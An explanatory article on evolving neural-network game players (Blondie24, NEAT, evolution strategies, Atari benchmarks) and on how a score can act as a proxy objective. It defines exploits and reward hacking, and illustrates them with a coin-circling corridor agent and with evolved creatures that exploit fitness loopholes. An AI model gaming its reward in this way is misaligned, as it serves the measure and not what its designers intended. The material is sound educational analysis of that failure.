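# Evolved neural-network agents in simple games and the optimisation of proxy objectives

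## What is an evolved game-playing agent, and why is its score a proxy?

An evolved game-playing agent is a neural network that plays a game and whose weights come from repeated variation and selection. A programmer starts with a batch of networks with random weights, lets each one play, keeps those that scored best, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers call this method neuroevolution. Most neural networks instead get their weights by backpropagation, which calculates the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Neuroevolution needs only one number for how well each network did, called its fitness. The fitness function is the rule that produces this number.

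In games, the fitness function is often simply the game score. The designer usually wants something else, such as a car that gets round a track or a player that wins at checkers, and uses the score because a computer can calculate it. A higher score usually goes with better play. When it doesn't, selection still favours the higher-scoring networks, even if they play worse, because it depends only on the score.

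### Observations, actions and the evolutionary cycle

For a program that learns to play, a game consists of observations, actions and a score. In CartPole, the usual beginner's exercise, the player has to keep a pole upright while it is hinged to a cart that slides along a track. *MorphoNAS* (2025) describes an observation in this task as four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and an action as a push to the left or right. An episode is one play from the start to the finish, or to a time limit. CartPole is a toy environment, meaning a small, fully simulated task with few actions and a fixed scoring rule. Atari video games are much more complex, since an observation can be the raw pixels of the screen and the actions are those of the original controller.

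An agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, which takes the observation as a list of numbers, combines them in layers of weighted sums, and produces an output for each possible action. The agent takes the action with the largest output. In their survey *Neuroevolution in Games*, Risi and Togelius (2014) call this direct action selection and distinguish it from an older arrangement in which the network only rates positions. A search program then tries possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best-rated position, so the policy is the network and the search together.

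Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution requires replication, variation and selection, and that a computer can supply all three. The program replicates a network by copying its weights in memory, then varies the copy by changing it at random. It selects networks using a fitness function, much as a horse breeder picks the fastest horses. For a legged robot, fitness might be the distance it walks before it falls. Before selecting, the program evaluates every network by letting it play. Many games involve chance, so the score from one episode may be misleading. *MorphoNAS* therefore averages the reward over a series of random episodes before converting it to a fitness between 0 and 1.

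### Blondie24

The best-known evolved board-game player is Blondie24, a checkers program named after a screen name its creators used on a gaming website. *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 2001) describes how they evolved it. Each of their networks had 5,046 weights and bias terms. It took the 32 playable squares of the board as input and output a single number between −1 and 1 that rated the position. A conventional search program looked two moves ahead for each side and chose the move with the best guaranteed outcome according to those ratings.

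Fifteen parent networks each produced one offspring, a copy with random noise added to every weight. Each of the thirty networks then played five games against randomly chosen opponents from the population. A win gave one point, a draw gave none, and a loss took away two. The fifteen networks with the most points became the next parents. After 840 generations, which took six months, Chellapilla and Fogel entered the best network's moves by hand in 165 games against people on the internet. Its rating reached about 2046, which was in the expert class (2000 to 2199) and higher than 99.61 per cent of the site's rated players. Risi and Togelius credit the network, Blondie24, with master level, one class higher than the original paper claims.

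In a control experiment, the network played fourteen games against an opponent that searched to the same depth but evaluated positions only by counting pieces. After a stronger program played out the unfinished games, the network had won ten and lost one. So evolution had encoded something about position in the weights, although Chellapilla and Fogel could not say what it was.

A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2, so a network that drew all five games could rank above one that won three and lost two, which scored −1. Chellapilla and Fogel chose these values as reasonable and claimed no more for them. They wanted a strong checkers player and selected for points scored against related networks, a proxy that worked well enough in this case.

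### Intention, fitness and behaviour

The checkers experiment lets us distinguish three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about what an agent "is trying to do". The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The fitness function gives the number that evolutionary search uses to rank the networks. Behaviour is what the finished network does when someone runs it. When designers optimise a measurable quantity in place of the intended objective, that quantity is a proxy objective.

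Any distance between the intention and the fitness function is the designer's own work, because nothing in a game dictates what to select for. Risi and Togelius list experiments that counted kills in the shooting game *Quake II*, waypoints or distance in car racing, and, in a simplified form of football, how long a team kept the ball. The choices can be stranger than these. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) evolves chess agents with the fitness

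F = 0.6·A + 0.2·C + 0.2·W,

where A is how often the agent agrees with the moves of a chess cartridge, C measures whether it agrees when the cartridge is confident and explores when it is not, and W is the win rate. On paper an agent could lose every game and still collect 0.8 of the available 1.0. Winning contributes a fifth of the fitness because the experimenters decided that it should.

A fitness function can also ignore winning altogether. *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a tool, Neatest, that evolves game-playing networks to test the game's software. Its fitness measures how far an episode stayed from a chosen branch of the program code. One term, the approach level, reflects how near the run came to the decision that guards the branch. The other scales the remaining distance x at that decision to x/(x+1), which is always below 1, so it can never outweigh a full step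 of the first term. If losing the game triggers the chosen branch, a network that loses quickly may be what the tester needs.

Experimenters who know that their fitness function is a proxy can separately record the outcome they want. *DSLE* (2026), a learning environment made from the boss fights of the video game *Dark Souls*, records wins separately from fitness. A perfect fight, in which the player defeats the boss without taking damage, has a fitness of 200, but the researchers count wins using the game's own flag for the boss's death.

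Fitness and behaviour are also separate because the score only determines which networks are copied. A network never receives its score unless the designer includes it as an observation. Chellapilla and Fogel use a thought experiment to show how little information this leaves. You sit down at a checkerboard knowing how the pieces move, but not the object of the game. Someone tells you when each game is over but not who won, and after at least five games gives you a point total. The network had even less to work with, because its weights did not change in response to its total. A low total meant only that it left no offspring. Whether an agent evolved this way pursues the score in any sense depends on the finished network and cannot be determined from the training procedure.

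### A corridor with a coin

In a small imaginary game, an agent stands in a corridor. An exit ten steps to its right is worth 20 points and ends the episode. A coin one step to its left is worth 1 point and reappears whenever the agent steps off its square, so the agent can score 1 point every two steps by moving back and forth, which we call circling the coin. The designer wants the agent to leave by the exit, but the fitness function is the total number of points at the end of the episode.

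Suppose that the network receives only its current square as input and has no memory, so it does the same thing every time it is on the starting square. Two policies are worth comparing: walking straight to the exit, and circling the coin until time runs out. With a limit of T steps, circling earns T/2 points and leaving earns 20, so the two policies tie at 40 steps. At a limit of 30 steps, circling earns only 15 points, so networks that walk to the exit rank first and their copies fill the next generation, as the designer intended. At 50 steps, circling earns 25 points, and networks that circle the coin take over.

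In both cases, the designer wanted the agent to reach the exit, and the corridor and prizes were the same. Changing only the time limit, which a programmer might pick for convenience, reversed the behaviour that selection favours.

The 30-step setting is safe only if the network does not observe how many steps remain. If the designer adds that number to the observation, the agent could also circle the coin until ten steps are left and then go.

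| Time limit | Leave at once | Circle the coin | Circle, then leave in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 steps | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 steps | 20 | 25 | 40 |

The late leaver beats both of its rivals at every limit in the table. It is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to leave promptly, rather than just to leave. The designer may not have considered the difference until an agent left late.

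An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy objective without serving the intended objective. Reward hacking is when a trained system scores well on its reward by using exploits. Both terms depend on what the designer intended. If the designer had wanted a coin collector, the circling agent would be a success and the agent that went to the exit would be a failure, even though the game, points and weights were the same.

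### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists have known about this problem for longer. Goodhart's law, from the British economist Charles Goodhart's writing on monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Campbell's law, from Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more social decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of Campbell's examples is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to particular items on the final test.

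Lehman and colleagues connect both laws to evolutionary search. They collected first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Some of the simulated creatures grew tall and fell over when the fitness function rewarded speed. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably the difference between what experimenters meant to select for and what they did select for. They add that a loophole in the measure is often easier to find than the intended behaviour.

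Unlike the Texarkana contractors in Campbell's cases, who knew about the test and had a motive to game it, a population of networks has no knowledge of its test and needs none. Random changes produce some networks that circle the coin, those networks outscore the others, and the next generation contains more of them. Goodhart's law covers both situations. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into several mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Deliberate gaming belongs only to the adversarial mechanism. The law also doesn't always hold. Blondie24's points were a proxy, yet its checkers skill rose with them over six months of selection.

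### Why researchers use simple games

The checkers run needed 126,000 games, with 150 in each of 840 generations. That many trials would be hard to run on a physical robot, and Risi and Togelius consider games a better testbed than mobile robotics. A small simulated game runs far faster than real time, and several copies can run side by side; *DSLE* does this even with *Dark Souls*. The score is also exact, because the game program computes it without a human judge, though an exact score may still measure the wrong thing, as the corridor's does. Finally, anyone can watch how the agent behaves. Evolved networks are largely black boxes, which Risi and Togelius name as the main reason to prefer other methods for some problems, but a viewer can notice an agent shuffling back and forth beside a coin without analysing its weights.

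The earliest evolved players mostly played board games. In the mid-1990s Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks for Othello without hand-coded rules (*Discovering Complex Othello Strategies*). Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks that beat a simple Go program on a 9×9 board within a few hundred generations (*Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*), and Weaver and Bossomaier bred networks that recommended moves directly (*Evolution of Neural Networks to Play the Game of Dots-and-Boxes*). Blondie24 came at the end of the decade. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen published NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights, and others applied it to racing and shooting games. Hausknecht and colleagues later evolved networks to play Atari 2600 games. According to Risi and Togelius, these networks beat human high scores in three games from raw screen data,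 while in many other games evolved networks barely learned to play. Two papers in 2017 brought the approach to the larger networks of modern machine learning. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) credits Salimans and colleagues with showing that evolution strategies can match reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, and Such and colleagues with scaling up genetic algorithms. Work continues, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) cites a 2025 textbook from MIT Press and a study that fine-tunes language models with evolution strategies. The evolved *Dark Souls* players in *DSLE* choose among 14 actions with only 1,514 parameters, less than a third as many as Blondie24 had.

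## How does evolutionary search train a network to play?

Most evolved game players come from one of two families of algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks and copies the best of them with mutations. An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one set of weights, tests random variations of it, and moves it towards those that scored well. The four algorithms below include two of each, and none uses backpropagation.

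In these methods, θ is the list of all the weights in a network, and F(θ) is the score the network earns in an episode. The list ε holds one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of a mutation. A mutated copy of the network has the weights θ + σε, so each weight typically shifts by about σ.

### A genetic algorithm that only mutates

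Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, wanted a baseline, so they deliberately used a very simple genetic algorithm. Their networks had more than four million weights and chose joystick actions from the pixels of Atari games. The first generation has random weights. After that, each generation goes like this:

1. The program plays one full episode with each of about 1,000 networks and records the final game score as the fitness.
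2. It sorts the networks by score and makes the top 20 the parents of the next generation. This is truncation selection.
3. It plays 30 more episodes with each of the top ten. The network with the highest mean score becomes the elite.
4. It picks one of the 20 parents at random, copies it and adds σε to the weights, with σ = 0.002. It does this 1,000 times, so a parent has about fifty offspring on average.
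5. It adds the elite to the new generation without any change.

Each episode began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, so a single score depended partly on luck. The extra episodes in step 3 reduce the effect of luck when choosing the elite, but the algorithm selects parents based on a single episode.

Truncation selection uses only the order of the scores, so a network that beats the twenty-first-ranked network by one point is as likely to be copied as one that beats it by ten thousand. Older genetic algorithms usually also combine two parents into one offspring (crossover), but Such and colleagues left this out for simplicity. They chose σ and the other settings from 36 candidates tried on six games, then kept them fixed for all thirteen games in the study, including those six.

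A thousand networks of four million weights take up a lot of memory. A computer's random number generator always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so the program records each network as the seed of its first ancestor plus one seed for every mutation since. It rebuilds the weights by replaying the mutations in order. This made the stored form of the final Atari networks 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller. The method works only for networks evolved this way, since an arbitrary set of weights has no list of seeds to rebuild it from.

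Such and colleagues tested whether this simple genetic algorithm does more than try many random networks and keep the highest-scoring one. They gave pure random search about the same number of game frames, and the genetic algorithm scored higher in all thirteen games, significantly so in nine.

### NEAT: evolving the wiring as well

Such and colleagues fixed the wiring of their networks in advance. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) is a genetic algorithm that evolves the wiring too, and it uses crossover, which combines parts of two parent networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* explains why crossover usually produces damaged offspring. For example, one network may solve a task using three hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and the outputs) in the order A, B, C. Another may hold the same nodes in the order C, B, A and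 behave identically. Crossing the two can produce C, B, C, which lacks whatever A did. With n hidden nodes there are n! equivalent orderings, and the problem is worse when the parents also differ in size.

NEAT solves this by numbering the genes. For each connection, a network's genome records the two nodes it joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. When a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it the next number in a global count, and the connection keeps that number in all descendants. Stanley and Miikkulainen call these numbers historical markings. In crossover, the program lines up the connections with matching numbers and takes each from either parent at random. Connections without a match come from the fitter parent.

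Two kinds of mutation make a network bigger. One connects two unconnected nodes. The other disables an existing connection and puts a new node between the two nodes it joined. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old connection's weight. The network then behaves almost as before, and later mutations can make the new node useful.

Even so, new structure usually lowers the score at first because the weights around it have not had time to adjust. Ordinary selection would remove it within a generation or so. NEAT therefore sorts the networks into species and lets them compete mainly with their own kind. The distance between two networks is

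δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄,

where D counts the unmatched genes whose numbers fall within the other network's range, E counts those beyond it, W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome. In most of their experiments Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4, and the limit for belonging to the same species to 3. Take a network with genes 1 to 5 and 8, and another with genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Genes 6, 7 and 8 count towards D, and 9 and 10 towards E. For genomes this small N may be set to 1, and the distance is then at least 5, so the two belong to different species.

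NEAT also stops a large species from crowding out a small one. It divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, which equals the species' average fitness. For example, a population of 150 might contain an established species of 140 networks that average 10 points and a new species of ten that average 8. If offspring were allocated by raw fitness, the new species would get about 8 of the 150 places, but with the adjusted values it gets about 67. Unlike truncation selection, this rule depends on the size of the scores and not only on their order, so a designer who squares the fitness function changes which species grow.

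Evolution in NEAT starts from networks with no hidden nodes, and added structure survives only if it helps. Other researchers had kept networks small by subtracting a size penalty from the fitness. Stanley and Miikkulainen objected that nobody knows how large the penalty should be, and that it may lead evolution to results that the designer of the original fitness function did not intend. A penalty meant to improve the fitness function can therefore introduce the proxy problem.

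The exclusive-or task tested whether NEAT adds structure when a task needs it. The network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which it can't do without hidden nodes. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after 32 generations on average. Its solutions averaged 2.35 hidden nodes, though one is enough.

A later version runs while somebody is playing. Stanley, Bryant and colleagues (2006), in *Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game*, point out that replacing a whole generation would change every on-screen character's behaviour at once. Every few ticks of the game clock, their version replaces one of the worst networks with a child of two of the best. In NERO, the player trains a team of simulated robots for battle by designing exercises and deciding which behaviour to reward, and so in effect writes the fitness function.

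### The canonical evolution strategy

An evolution strategy has no lineages to keep apart, because after each generation it merges the successful mutations into a single network. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, took a basic version from the 1970s and trained Atari networks of about 1.7 million weights with it. In each generation the program makes λ mutated copies of the central network, plays one episode with each, sorts the mutations by score, and keeps the best μ. The new centre is

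θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_με_μ),

where ε₁ is the mutation with the highest score, ε₂ the next, and so on. The recombination weights are

w_i = [log(μ + 0.5) − log(i)] / Σ_j [log(μ + 0.5) − log(j)],

with the sum running from j = 1 to μ. They add up to 1 and fall off quickly with rank.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used λ = 798 because they had 400 processors, reserved one for testing the centre, and ran two networks on each of the other 399. They tried values of μ from 10 to 400 and settled on 50 for all games, although the best value differed from game to game. They also dropped the usual rule for adjusting σ during training because, with so many weights and at most a few thousand updates, it hardly changed σ.

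One generation is easy to work out by hand with μ = 3. The numerators are log(3.5) − log(1) = 1.253, log(3.5) − log(2) = 0.560 and log(3.5) − log(3) = 0.154. Dividing by their sum, 1.967, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. Now suppose that a policy has only two weights, θ = (0.50, −0.20), that σ is 0.1, and that five mutated copies play the corridor game with the coin and the exit under a limit of 50 steps. Two of them stand still, score nothing and drop out. The other three are these:

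| Behaviour | Score | Mutation ε | Recombination weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the coin | 25 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.64 |
| Walks to the exit | 20 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.28 |
| Stops on the coin | 1 | (−1.0, 2.0) | 0.08 |

For the first weight, the average mutation is 0.64 × 1.0 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.08 × (−1.0) = 0.70. For the second, it is 0.64 × (−0.5) + 0.28 × 1.0 + 0.08 × 2.0 = 0.12. Multiplying by σ gives a step of (0.070, 0.012), so the new centre is (0.570, −0.188). None of the five copies had these weights, so nobody knows yet how the new centre will play. A genetic algorithm would have kept the coin-circler and the exit-walker as separate parents.

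With a limit of 30 steps, the exit scores higher than the coin, so the top two mutations swap their weights. The update step becomes (0.052, 0.066), which points in quite a different direction. Multiplying the winning score by a thousand would not change the update, because the formula uses only the order of the scores.

### Climbing a smoothed score

Chrabaszcz and colleagues were responding to Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their strategy also moves a single centre, but it uses all the mutations instead of just the best, since a low score is evidence about which direction to avoid. It has an explicit mathematical target, the average score of randomly perturbed copies of the network:

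J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)].

Averaging is useful because F itself may have no useful slope. For example, a policy with one weight might walk to the exit for 20 points if the weight is above zero and otherwise stand still and score nothing. Plotted against the weight, the score is two flat lines with a jump between them, so at a weight of −0.1 a tiny change in either direction makes no difference. But if σ is 0.1, about 16 per cent of the perturbed copies land above zero, so the average, J, is about 3.2 and rises as the weight increases. This depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.02, only about three copies in ten million would cross the jump, and in practice the search would never find the exit.

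The slope of J is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

This formula contains no derivative of F. Moving θ slides the bell curve of perturbed networks along while F stays where it is, so only the curve needs differentiating, and at a distance σε from its centre its relative rate of change is ε/σ. The program estimates the average from n episodes and takes a step of size α:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n).

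Each mutation pulls the centre in its own direction with a force equal to its score.

The estimate is very noisy on its own. If all the networks score near 1,000, nearly all of the sum is 1,000 times random numbers that cancel only on average. Salimans and colleagues therefore use mirrored sampling, in which they test both ε and −ε for every mutation ε. If the two scores are F⁺ and F⁻, the pair contributes (F⁺ − F⁻)ε, so whatever the scores have in common cancels exactly.

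They also replace the scores with their ranks before taking the step. Suppose that one mirrored pair scores 25 and 0 and another scores 20 and 1. With raw scores, each pair's weight in the step is the difference between its two scores, so the weights are 25 and 19. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who reimplemented the algorithm, scale the ranks to run from 0 to just below 1, so the four scores become 0.75, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the 25 had been 25,000, the second pair would have had almost no influence under raw scores, but the ranks would be the same. Salimans and colleagues use ranks to remove the influence of such outliers, and say that this also makes the search less likely to get caught early in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better ones exist. With ranks, the step no longer strictly follows the slope of J. It favours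 directions in which networks place well within their batch, regardless of the margin.

On Atari, many perturbed networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, and the search cannot find better networks by comparing ones that all behave alike. Salimans and colleagues found that they also needed virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a reference batch of observations from the start of training. This made the networks more sensitive to small differences in the image, so their actions varied more.

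Whether this counts as evolution is partly a matter of taste. Such and colleagues classify it as a gradient-based method because it estimates a gradient and follows it, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues call it equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm. Here, "gradient-based reinforcement learning" means only training that adjusts the weights by backpropagation, using the rewards that arrive during an episode.

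### One total per episode

An Atari episode may contain thousands of actions, but all four algorithms receive only the total score when it ends. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps left, takes the coin, and then walks to the exit, for a total of 21. That total doesn't show that the first step earned 1 point and the last earned 20, or that any of the steps in between were necessary. Evolutionary search doesn't need this information because it changes the whole policy, plays again, and compares totals.

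Gradient-based reinforcement learning directly faces the credit assignment problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. In policy gradient methods, the network gives each action a probability, the agent samples its actions from those probabilities, and backpropagation raises the probability of actions that went with high returns. Even the simplest version, which weights the update for every action by the episode's total reward, uses the list of actions the agent took. More refined versions also use the size and timing of each reward.

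Salimans and colleagues point out that if no single action has much influence on the return, the variance of a policy gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps T, because each step adds its own random choice. An evolution strategy makes its random choice once per episode, when it perturbs the weights, so the variance of its estimate does not depend on the episode's length. However, the method resembles measuring a slope by taking trial steps in random directions, and in the general case the number of updates it needs grows with the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the problem matters, rather than the number of weights. For example, duplicating every input to a simple linear model doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, and the strategy behaves exactly as before if the noise and the learning rate are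 halved.

Gradient-based methods often shorten the effective episode by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step the agent waits for it. This reduces noise but biases the result when actions have long-lasting effects. Some methods also clip rewards, capping each one at a common maximum, often 1, to keep the updates manageable. Discounting and clipping both change what training optimises, and the table shows how for the corridor with a limit of 30 steps, where the coin-circler collects a point on every odd step and the other agent reaches the exit on step ten.

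| Training signal | Leave at once | Circle the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 20 | 15 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 2.68 | 2.77 |
| Each reward clipped at 1, no discount | 1 | 15 |

A mild discount does not change the ranking, but a harsh one narrowly reverses it. Clipping, which is meant only to make training stable, makes the exit worth no more than a single coin, so a designer who had carefully chosen 20 points for the exit would still end up with an agent that circles for coins. The evolutionary methods use the undiscounted total, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues left their rewards unclipped. This keeps the proxy closer to the printed score, though not necessarily to what the designer wanted. They noticed that their agents concentrated on the most valuable rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main aim of the game. The rank transformation does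 not reduce the exit's value to that of a coin, as clipping does, because it is applied to each episode's total reward.

The two approaches also explore differently. A policy gradient agent varies single actions, while an evolved agent uses the same mutated weights for a whole episode and so responds similarly to similar situations. Such and colleagues suggest that this consistency may be one reason their algorithm did well. Keeping the weights fixed during an episode also makes the search less sensitive to how often the agent acts. Salimans and colleagues found that training on *Pong* was about equally fast whether the agent chose a new action on every frame or on every second, third or fourth frame. The choice of interval is often critical for gradient-based methods.

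The single total makes it easier to spread the search across many computers. If the machines know each other's random seeds, each can reconstruct every mutation, so they need to exchange only scores, whereas machines that share a policy gradient have to send a number for every weight. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. To keep the processors busy, they also cap the length of episodes and adjust the cap during training, for example to twice the current average. A moving cap can in principle change which behaviour the search favours, as the time limit does in the corridor, though they treat it as an engineering detail.

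According to figures from its advocates, the evolution strategy needed between three and ten times as much play as A3C, a well-known policy gradient method, to match it on most Atari games. Leaving out backpropagation partly offsets this by saving about two thirds of the computation per episode. One billion frames with the evolution strategy took about as much computation as 320 million with A3C.

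### Tools and scale in 2025 and 2026

Evolving a network to play a small game requires no special equipment. Programmers can get NEAT from open-source libraries such as neat-python and SharpNEAT, and the *Dark Souls* agents of 2026 had so few weights that a computer can easily store a separate copy for each member of the population. Storing these copies is harder when networks have billions of weights, and mutating each network separately means producing and moving billions of random numbers per network. Until recently, this limited evolution strategies to small models or small populations.

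Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, get round the problem with an algorithm called EGGROLL. Most weights in a large network form rectangular tables, or matrices, with m rows and n columns. Instead of drawing mn random numbers for a mutation, EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with only r columns, and multiplies them:

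E = (1/√r) A Bᵀ.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The whole population can share the original weights, and each member needs only a small correction. A single mutation is very restricted, but the update averages many of them, so it can change the matrix in any direction if the population is large enough.

In the example above, using thin mutations barely increases the variance of the search. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that a full mutation has a variance factor of mn + 1 and that the thin version adds 2(m + n + 1)/r, which here is about 16,000 on top of 17 million, or a tenth of one per cent. Thin mutations also introduce a systematic error, which shrinks as r grows or σ falls. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies the method to networks whose units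 emit all-or-nothing pulses, and which therefore lack the smooth derivatives that backpropagation relies on.

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than the plain method at large population sizes, and that it does as well as ordinary ES when agents learn tasks from scratch. They used their largest population, of 1,048,576 members, to train a language model that calculates only in 8-bit whole numbers. It predicted test text slightly better than a conventional model trained by backpropagation (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better), but the two models had different designs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Their largest population was at least a hundred times larger than that of Salimans and colleagues, which Sarkar and colleagues put at 1,440 (the number of parallel workers in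 the Salimans paper) and Such and colleagues put at 10,000.

Evolution strategies also behave differently on large networks. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, an evolution strategy on d weights converges to following the ordinary slope of the score if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For a billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.00003. Mutations that small leave little of the smoothing that let the one-weight policy find its exit from a distance, so at this scale an evolution strategy resembles gradient ascent on the score itself, with the slope estimated from episode totals.

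## How well do evolved agents play, and where do they get stuck?

Evolved networks have beaten the best recorded human scores on a few Atari games and scored zero on others. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2014 and 2019, when evolutionary search performed roughly as well as gradient-based learning. It no longer does on most of these games, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The failures still show what happens when a search is guided only by the final score.

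### Sixty-one games in 2014

In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) compared four algorithms on 61 games. The simplest evolved the weights of a network with fixed wiring. The second, CMA-ES, is an evolution strategy that also learns which directions of mutation have worked so far. The third was NEAT, and the fourth was HyperNEAT, which uses NEAT to evolve a small network that calculates the weights of a much larger one. For each game, the search ran for 150 generations of 100 networks, or 15,000 episodes, and an episode could last about thirteen minutes of game time.

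They also varied the input. Some networks received the positions of objects, such as cars or ghosts, that the researchers had identified by hand. Others received a coarse grid of the colours on the screen, and a third group received random numbers unrelated to the game. The networks that received colours had more than 900,000 weights, and only HyperNEAT could handle that many.

Each game has its own scoring system, so Hausknecht and colleagues expressed a score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that game. With objects as input, NEAT came first at 0.67 and HyperNEAT second at 0.34. HyperNEAT dropped to −0.46 when its input was screen colours. Much of the success therefore depended on people having identified the objects beforehand.

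Evolved players beat the best human scores the researchers could find on *Bowling* (252 against 237), *Kung-Fu Master* (99,800 against 65,130) and *Video Pinball* (407,876 against 56,851). All three scores came from the simplest of the four algorithms. But across the 33 games with a known human record, people were far ahead on average. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to explore rooms and collect keys, the best evolved score was 340 and the human record was 70,500. On *Pitfall*, the best network from every search scored 0. Random play loses about 383 points on average in that game, so selection could favour networks that avoided losses. But the first treasure is many screens from the start, past crocodiles and swinging vines, and no network scored above 0 for selection to favour.

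### Evolution against gradient-based learning

Three years later Salimans and colleagues tested their evolution strategy on 51 games, with pixels as input. It beat the published scores of A3C, a policy gradient method, on 23 games and lost on 28. On some games the scores were very far apart. The evolution strategy scored 11,200 on *Kangaroo* to A3C's 106, but only 9.5 on *Breakout* to A3C's 552.

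Such and colleagues found the same patchiness when they added their genetic algorithm and a second gradient-based method, DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward from each action. Of their thirteen games, A3C had the best score on four and the other three methods on three each. These are six of the games:

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
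|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 76,273 | 26,371 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |

The comparison is rough because DQN trained on 200 million frames and the other methods on a billion, and only the A3C scores come from episodes that began at positions taken from human play. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days.

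The scores for random search, the baseline in the last column, are the most surprising. Random search lost to the genetic algorithm on every game, but it beat DQN on three of the thirteen games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. One of its networks played *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for going inside. The network crossed four rows and came back three times, finished the igloo, went straight in, and then did it again on a harder level. It scored 3,620, and Such and colleagues found it in under an hour. In 200 further episodes with different random starts, its median score was 3,170, so it had not just memorised one lucky sequence of moves.

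Such and colleagues conclude that many Atari games may be easier than the low scores of well-known algorithms suggest. Good policies for these games seem to be common among random networks, so a method that fails to find them has a flaw. Evolution's success on these games is also less impressive for the same reason. On *Skiing* and *Venture*, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection had taken place.

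Chrabaszcz and colleagues showed that results depend heavily on the starting point. They trained both the older, simpler evolution strategy and their own version of the Salimans algorithm three times on each of eight games. With the longer of two training times, the simple strategy was significantly better in nine of the 24 paired comparisons and significantly worse in seven. Its three runs on *Pong* used identical settings but ended with average scores of 21.0 (a perfect result), 11.2 and −9.8.

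Gradient-based methods were improving quickly by then. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved short computer programs instead of networks and compared their scores with published results. The programs outscored every other artificial player in the comparison on eight of 61 games. But they scored only 13 on *Breakout*, against 767 for a version of A3C with memory, and 724 on *Seaquest*, against 39,097 for an improved DQN. Two years later, a paper on a gradient-based agent was titled *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark* (cited in *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT*, 2021), a claim that could not be made for any of these evolved players.

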